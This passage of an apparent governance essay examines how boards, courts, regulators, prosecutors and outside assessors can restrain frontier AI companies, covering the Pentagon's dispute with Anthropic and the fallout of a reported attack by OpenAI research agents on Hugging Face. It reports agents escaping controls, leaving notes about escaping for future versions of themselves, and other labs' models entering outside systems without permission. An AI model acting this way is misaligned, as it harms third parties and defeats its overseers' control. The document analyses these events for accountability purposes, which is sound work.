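OpenAI's board already includes a former government official, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who sits on its safety committee. He ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, until February 2024 and joined the board that June.

Nakasone's expertise is useful because careful release decisions achieve little if someone steals the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. Nakasone knows how such states operate and which US officials to contact. He can also ask how OpenAI contains its own agents, which is partly a problem of computer security.

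Critics feared that Nakasone might help the government obtain OpenAI users' data. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal and told people never to trust OpenAI. Under Nakasone, the NSA had acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet use without a warrant, and OpenAI holds the private conversations of an enormous number of people. There is no public evidence that he has helped the government obtain any of them, but users would find it hard to detect such help. A company that wanted only his technical advice could also have hired him as a consultant without giving him a vote on the board.

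Nakasone may also be more useful to OpenAI in its dealings with the government than he is to the government. *Regulation and Corporate Boards* found that companies add directors with political experience when their industry becomes more regulated. After the United States deregulated natural gas extraction in 1986, extraction companies reduced the number of such directors. This suggests companies recruit former officials partly to help them deal with the state. Nakasone's career gives no reason to think of him as the public's representative on the board, though that doesn't mean he would approve an unsafe model.

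### Is the government more cautious than the executives?

A government has good reasons to be careful. It gains less from a successful release than the company does, and it has to deal with the consequences of a disaster. But it may also want the most capable models for its armed forces, or fear that another country will build them first.

In 2026 the US government was sometimes the more cautious party, and it restrained one company without a seat on its board. In June it issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, which shut off access to its most advanced Mythos and Fable models to comply. By the end of the month, Anthropic had taken steps to address officials' safety concerns and had permission to restore access, according to Avcioglu.

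Three months earlier, another part of the same government had punished Anthropic for being too restrictive.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

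On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both gave these orders in social media posts that cited no legal authority, according to Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. In March the Pentagon formally made the designation under two laws. It gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

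Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results depended on a few words in the law. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this wording did not describe a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract, and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the government (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

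The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also thought that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation. So the two courts disagreed about both why the government acted and what the law means.

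The appeals ruling could discourage safety measures unrelated to surveillance or weapons. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and under this reading of the law, the Pentagon could exclude a company for doing so if the refusals interfered with something it wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reaches a similar conclusion in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, and the firm asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying its bills would now be a risk as well.

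The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected leaders are supposed to decide how a democracy's armed forces operate, and Anthropic's founders were not elected. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, so it doesn't show that the government would approve a model that might escape human control.

OpenAI's experience suggests the argument may have been more about who sets the limits than about what they are. Its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says companies like it should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. The published wording doesn't show who would decide whether a particular use broke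 the rules.

In both March and June, officials wanted the final say over who could use a powerful model and for what, which explains the two events together better than caution or recklessness does. Government appointees would presumably bring the same priority to a company's board. They might well support stronger protection against foreign spies but resist any limit on the government itself.

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's demands. It lost its Pentagon work but kept its limits on government use, and the appeals court noted that its valuation had since risen above $900 billion. If the Pentagon had held one of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, it would have known the company's negotiating position but could not have forced it to give in. A government golden share with a veto over such limits would have ended the dispute at once.

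In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits over which the talks had failed (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”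 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

### Secrets a director cannot share

A security clearance could make a director much better informed. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign spy works at the company, or that a rival country is further behind than the executives claim. But the director could not repeat this to colleagues without clearances. They would have to trust the director's judgment or ignore it.

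If a board halted a model because of secret intelligence, it might be forbidden to tell employees why, and they could revolt as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Government officials could reduce this risk, for example by stating publicly that they had seen the evidence and agreed with the decision, but employees would still have to trust the officials.

Closer ties with the state can also hide executives' influence. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on new military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI. Three watchdog groups sued, saying the panel breaks federal rules on open meetings and balanced membership. The judge has not yet ruled, but she described the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" when she ordered it to keep its records (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon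 Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)). Officials on AI company boards and AI executives on government panels may come to adopt each other's views while telling the public little.

### One national project with an expert board

The most complete form of state involvement would be a government project to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against it. One of the paper's seven recommendations is a board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or refuse important decisions, particularly whether to train a new model or give an existing one more autonomy.

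The other recommendations are meant to keep the board informed. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever they had increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, or when a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Effective computing power takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Such a system only helps if staff recognise an emergency, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the Hugging Face attack.

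This board would have more formal authority than any other body discussed so far. It would decide before training begins, when stopping would waste the least, and shareholders could not vote it out. If the project had absorbed every US laboratory, researchers who disliked a refusal could not take their work to a domestic rival.

It is more doubtful that the board would want to stop the project. A government that built AGI would probably do it to beat China. The project's leaders would therefore have staked their careers on speed, and the board would have to tell them, and perhaps the President, to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping the option of abandoning the race if nobody can find a safe way to win it, but a statute can't make a president want to use it. The board's independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the President could dismiss them.

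The project would also put the most powerful AI under one chain of command. If a president overrode the board, classification might keep the public from finding out, and there would be no independent developer with the expertise to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for such "internal power grabs" from the start. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping the private companies separate and giving an expert board the same veto over training at each one. A president who wanted to misuse the technology would then need the cooperation of several companies.

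## Regulators, prosecutors and outside inspectors

California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report serious accidents. None of them requires a regulator to approve a training run before it begins. Prosecutors can demand more, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess its models from inside the company.

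### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing a code of practice. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to satisfy the act in some other way.

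| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties under the act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how the company makes sure staff apply it | Much the same | Assign responsibility for risk at every level, including oversight by the board |
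| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel for reports | No new protection | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of the company's policy |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

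The EU code has the most extensive requirements for how a company is run. Companies that sign it must decide who is responsible for each risk, who monitors it, who checks that work independently, and which part of the board oversees them all. Many banks divide work similarly among managers, risk specialists and internal auditors. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the code, adds independent assessments of models and a review of the policy at least once a year. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither state's law allows.

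For a board, the most useful part of SB 53 may be its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person. Directors therefore get some information that the chief executive has not summarised for them. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should see it too, because he is entitled to whatever OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive. But these rules would not have covered most of what Sutskever told the board in 2023, which concerned Altman's honesty with colleagues more than any catastrophic danger.

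The deadlines for reporting incidents start only once the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have led to a warning during the attack. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception that a model uses to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it.

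### Forty minutes of revenue

SB 53's largest fine for one violation, $1 million, is small for a leading developer. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so that fine would equal about forty minutes of its revenue, and New York's $3 million would equal two hours. The EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would be about $390 million, or eleven days' worth. Even for the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

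A company could face fines for several violations at once. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

SB 53 may also make it easier for shareholders to sue directors. Zurn noted in the Boeing ruling that directors may take business risks but may not choose to break the law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so directors who knowingly let executives ignore the framework would be letting the company break the law, and shareholders could accuse them of bad faith. That accusation would be much harder to make about a release that was reckless but legal. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court, but the prospect of such a lawsuit could worry a director more than a fine that the company would pay.

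### What companies have promised

Under SB 53, a company's duties depend heavily on what it writes in its framework. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scores for risk governance, which includes board oversight, were little better, with a median of 20%. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Directors would have little basis for holding executives to such a promise.

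These scores measure what companies have promised, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Low scores are also partly to be expected in such a young field. But Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most companies could promise their boards far more just by copying others.

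OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how much these documents can leave to executives. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for each model. The company's leadership may approve or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can overrule the leadership's decisions, as the 2025 agreements confirm, but only if it learns about them.

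### A reason to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to put less in the framework. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also lets them keep other safety policies outside the framework, and it does not require them to follow those policies.

OpenAI has done something like this. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping the older *Preparedness Framework* as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" and lists several promises that appear only in the old one:

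- OpenAI will stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research.
- It will work with outside groups to evaluate models and test safeguards. In the new framework, it only "may" seek outside input.
- The Safety Advisory Group will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

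Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had written safeguards for it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, 2026, four days before it announced Astra's rating. The old framework requires adequate safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not the company plans to release it. If that promise had been in the document that California can enforce under SB 53, the state could have asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had broken it.

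OpenAI, however, says it wrote the new document to meet the "baseline legal requirements" and will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* where its practices go beyond the law. There is some evidence for this, because OpenAI applied the older framework to Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported in August that the company was revising that framework.

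The new framework is broader than the old one in some respects. It covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the old one applies only to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. But it covers models used inside the company only when the risk is that a model will get round human oversight.

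Executives short of time will probably take more care over the promises that carry a penalty, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has abandoned its older ones. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by specifying the minimum that the frameworks must contain, so that a company could not lower its legal risk simply by promising less.

### Letters, inquiries and a subpoena

Prosecutors don't have to rely on a company's framework. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, prosecutors and other officials began demanding records under much older powers.

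On August 4, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that this included any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. Such a letter makes it much riskier for a company to delete records, though it doesn't give investigators access to them. After receiving one, a company would find it hard to explain a disappearing email like the one Sutskever used in 2023.

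In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he called OpenAI's handling of the tests "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1 and asked for documents about the company's internal policies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list further inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and by attorneys general in Alabama, Montana and Florida.

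California subpoenaed OpenAI at about the time Hawley's deadline expired. Bonta called the subpoena part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. The 2025 agreements already entitled California to regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, but a subpoena is stronger because a court can enforce it. Bonta could use one to find out whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warning signs in May and June.

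Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators will ask the wrong questions. They object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned", because these words make the attack sound like something that merely happened to OpenAI. They would start with managers' decisions, such as loosening some rules for these tests and resuming them on July 7. They also point out that OpenAI acted slowly. It confirmed on July 20 that its models were responsible, but did not shut down the research models until July 23 and found a last copy still running on July 29.

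Nguyen and colleagues' approach is more useful for restraining executives, since an investigator can ask who approved each decision and what that person knew. But they go too far in suggesting that the models' behaviour is a distraction. OpenAI's staff misread the warning signs partly because they didn't expect agents to cooperate in this way, and whether they should have expected it depends on what earlier models had done.

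### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first any state has brought over the cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he made two claims under laws that apply to businesses generally. He did not sue under SB 53. The first claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a whole community and not just particular victims.

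Most of the published allegations about management concern its decision to continue testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In a statement, Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports the allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

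The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK explains that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the number makes it harder for managers to argue that the July attack surprised them.

Bonta named both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. He did not name Altman or any director, but he listed 100 unidentified defendants, which allows him to add people later. The Foundation's inclusion matters because its board oversees safety. If California wins, the state could ask the judge for an order covering the Safety and Security Committee, such as a requirement that the committee have its own staff or receive every report of an escaped agent.

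California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted the 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face, the penalty would be $85 million, less than three days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. For misleading statements, a court might count every person who received one, and the total could be far higher.

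The order to change practices could therefore matter more than the money. A judge can punish executives who disobey an order, and employees can't reverse one by threatening to resign. But judges know little about containing AI agents, so the order would probably rely on standards that experts had proposed. Getting the order could also take years. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took nearly two years to reach trial, and by the time a judge rules on this case, OpenAI will be testing much more capable models.

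OpenAI says Bonta appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission. That may be a reason to investigate those companies too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. If the danger was widely known, OpenAI could have foreseen it more easily.

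No court has yet ruled on either claim. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If the two sides get as far as exchanging evidence, they will have to establish who saw those signs and who decided to continue.

California's willingness to restrain AI companies is less certain than its authority to do so. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and half of that was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but because California depends so much on these two companies, it may prefer better safeguards to an order stopping either from training new models.

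### The accord with President Trump

The federal government has relied more on promises. At the end of September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a document on "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for artificial intelligence. CBS News describes the document as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for SpaceX. Jensen Huang also signed for Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use.

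The companies also agreed to independent assessments of those controls, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI gave this commitment as one reason for inviting outside assessors, so the accord has already had some visible effect.

But a company that breaks a voluntary promise to the president faces no set penalty, and the president may not want to enforce the promise strictly. Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. His administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude also suggests the administration will not always welcome limits a company sets for itself. If Congress treated the accord as a substitute for state laws, executives would no longer have even the weak legal duties those laws impose.

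The accord could still help indirectly. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety, and a company that signed the accord, advertised its internal controls and then neglected them might face a similar accusation. An employee or director could also cite the promise when arguing with executives. Both would be easier if the companies had agreed on something more specific than robust controls.

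### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued. All four are research organisations that already study the safety or inner workings of AI models. On September 12, Altman had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models while OpenAI trains them.

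The terms differ between the groups, and each has an important limit:

| Assessor | What OpenAI provides | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Released and unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
| METR | Copies of the model from different stages of one training run, with monitoring records | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
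| Transluce | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | It may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Access to internal models and systems during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more than outside evaluators usually get. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit had only six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

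This access is still far from what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the groups can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

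An employee may hesitate to speak even with permission. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage others whether or not they were justified. SB 53 may not reassure employees, because it protects those who report a catastrophic danger to certain colleagues, the attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who report it to an outside assessor.

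thezvi also notes that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That was a central question after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's monitors had not run. Apollo might come across a similar failure, because it will examine whether models misbehave during internal use and whether anyone would notice. It would be simpler to give one group the task of comparing OpenAI's policies with its practice, as an internal auditor would.

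### What the assessors can do with bad news

Under the published terms, no assessor can stop a training run or a release, but assessors can inform people who have that power and tell the public part of what they find.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Transluce has similar rights and will list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

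This right to describe the limits of their work is probably the assessors' best protection, because a company's refusal of a reasonable request will appear in a public report. Executives could still prefer an embarrassing refusal to an alarming discovery, and readers would have to guess whether that was why they refused.

Transluce has the clearest terms for disputes. It takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it may also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, which gives it a source of information besides the company's own staff. If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the committee will learn of it without the public knowing. The committee could then order changes, but outsiders couldn't tell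 if it ignored the warning.

Government examiners at the largest US banks work on site for years. The law entitles them to the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. By comparison, OpenAI's assessors have expertise that few governments could match, but they work under short contracts with the company they are examining. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to extend their access. Transluce is at least taking no payment for the pilot. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful because thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and compares its role to contract work.

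Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access was the stronger commitment, and Altman promised the same. Whether Anthropic's assessors get more in practice will depend on details such as whom they may interview and what they may publish. OpenAI's example suggests waiting for those details before judging the pledge. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it cited the accord with Trump and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's promise. thezvi fears that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilots will turn out to be a step towards the stronger one.

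Reuters reports that some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Auditors with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate for access to a company's Slack. For now, the most promising development is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results influence decisions to release models, so outsiders might learn whether executives ever change their plans because of a bad result.

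## Whether a company in a race can restrain itself

Outside assessors can warn OpenAI's safety committee about a dangerous model, and the committee can order a delay. Neither has any authority over Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. Sceptics therefore doubt that a company's own checks can achieve much while its competitors keep going. Their argument has four steps:

1. Restraint is costly. A company that delays a model gives up revenue and may lose its lead.
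2. The people who bear the cost can leave. Employees can join a rival, investors can stop paying, and suppliers of computing power can favour someone else.
3. Rivals continue. They take the customers and researchers that the cautious company gives up.
4. An internal overseer who insists on restraint therefore either gives in or makes the company irrelevant.

The first three statements could all be true even if the fourth is false. A company that is far enough ahead can delay briefly without losing its lead, and employees who are free to leave may choose to stay.

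Two weeks after OpenAI rehired Altman, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita similarly argued that even creative corporate structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, according to Board Agenda. He said nobody had yet designed one that reliably does. He also argued that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a cautious board to shut it down. He concluded that company boards cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

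Tallarita does give boards a role until governments take over. He recommends looking for ways to make safety profitable and choosing directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. His point about timing also applies to governments, because a regulator that waited for an uncontrollable system to appear would be too late.

### Employees with shares

A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, tries to explain how a company loses its social purpose. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were thinking of companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Directors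 who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before a bidder can take over.

OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, but the chapter argues that they overlooked a greater threat from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own shares. These people and firms want profits as much as any investor does, and the company can't operate without them. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

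Shares also change how employees feel about risk. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to triple a company's value or ruin it. An employee who earns only a salary gains little if the strategy succeeds and loses a job if it fails. For an employee who also owns $5 million in shares, the strategy raises the expected value of those shares to $7.5 million, which may be worth the risk of unemployment, especially if other AI companies want to hire that employee. In early 2024, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that implied the company was worth $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

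The chapter considers several legal tools that might stop the drift and finds a weakness in each:

| Tool | Why it may fall short |
|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Courts defer to directors, and the public can't sue them for neglecting the mission |
| Control by a nonprofit | Its directors are far from the daily business and may misjudge how staff and suppliers will react |
| A trust that elects directors | Trustees with one-year terms may form little attachment to the company, and shareholders are unlikely to sue them for being too lax |
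| Pay that depends on safety | Safety is hard to measure, the board doing the measuring may itself drift, and some harms appear long after the shares are paid out |
| Bonds that reward a social mission | Too few investors will accept lower returns |

The bonds are the least familiar of these. One kind needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, and the new shares would make everyone else's worth less. Either would give employees and investors a financial reason to protect the mission, and the company could use the money to pay staff in cash so that they owned fewer shares. But a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to find enough lenders who care that much about its purpose.

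The chapter presents its account of OpenAI's 2023 crisis as speculative, but later events support part of it. OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control. Its directors were prepared to give up that structure, but public officials preserved it, as Tallarita might have predicted.

Employees are less uniformly in favour of speed than the theory implies. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter asking for new tools to slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling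 with our lives". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he was the second Anthropic employee in about two weeks to resign with a public warning about safety.

A board that delayed a model for a clear safety reason might therefore keep more of its staff than OpenAI's directors could have in 2023. A reckless company might also lose people who are hard to replace. But employees risked very little by signing the letter. They asked Washington to support an international effort and did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Employees have shown that they can defeat a board, but it is much less certain whether they would use this power against a delay they thought was justified, particularly if the delay cost them millions of dollars.

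### Guardians who do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that a company's internal overseers may do too much, whereas most sceptics expect them to be too weak. They define "guardians" as people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else, and may override investors to pursue a social mission. Guardians can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

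Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that independent directors would protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations. For two decades they settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

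Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but the seller no longer needed a licence from them. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. The new owner introduced term limits that removed three directors, including the chair, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Some of them are challenging the changes in court.

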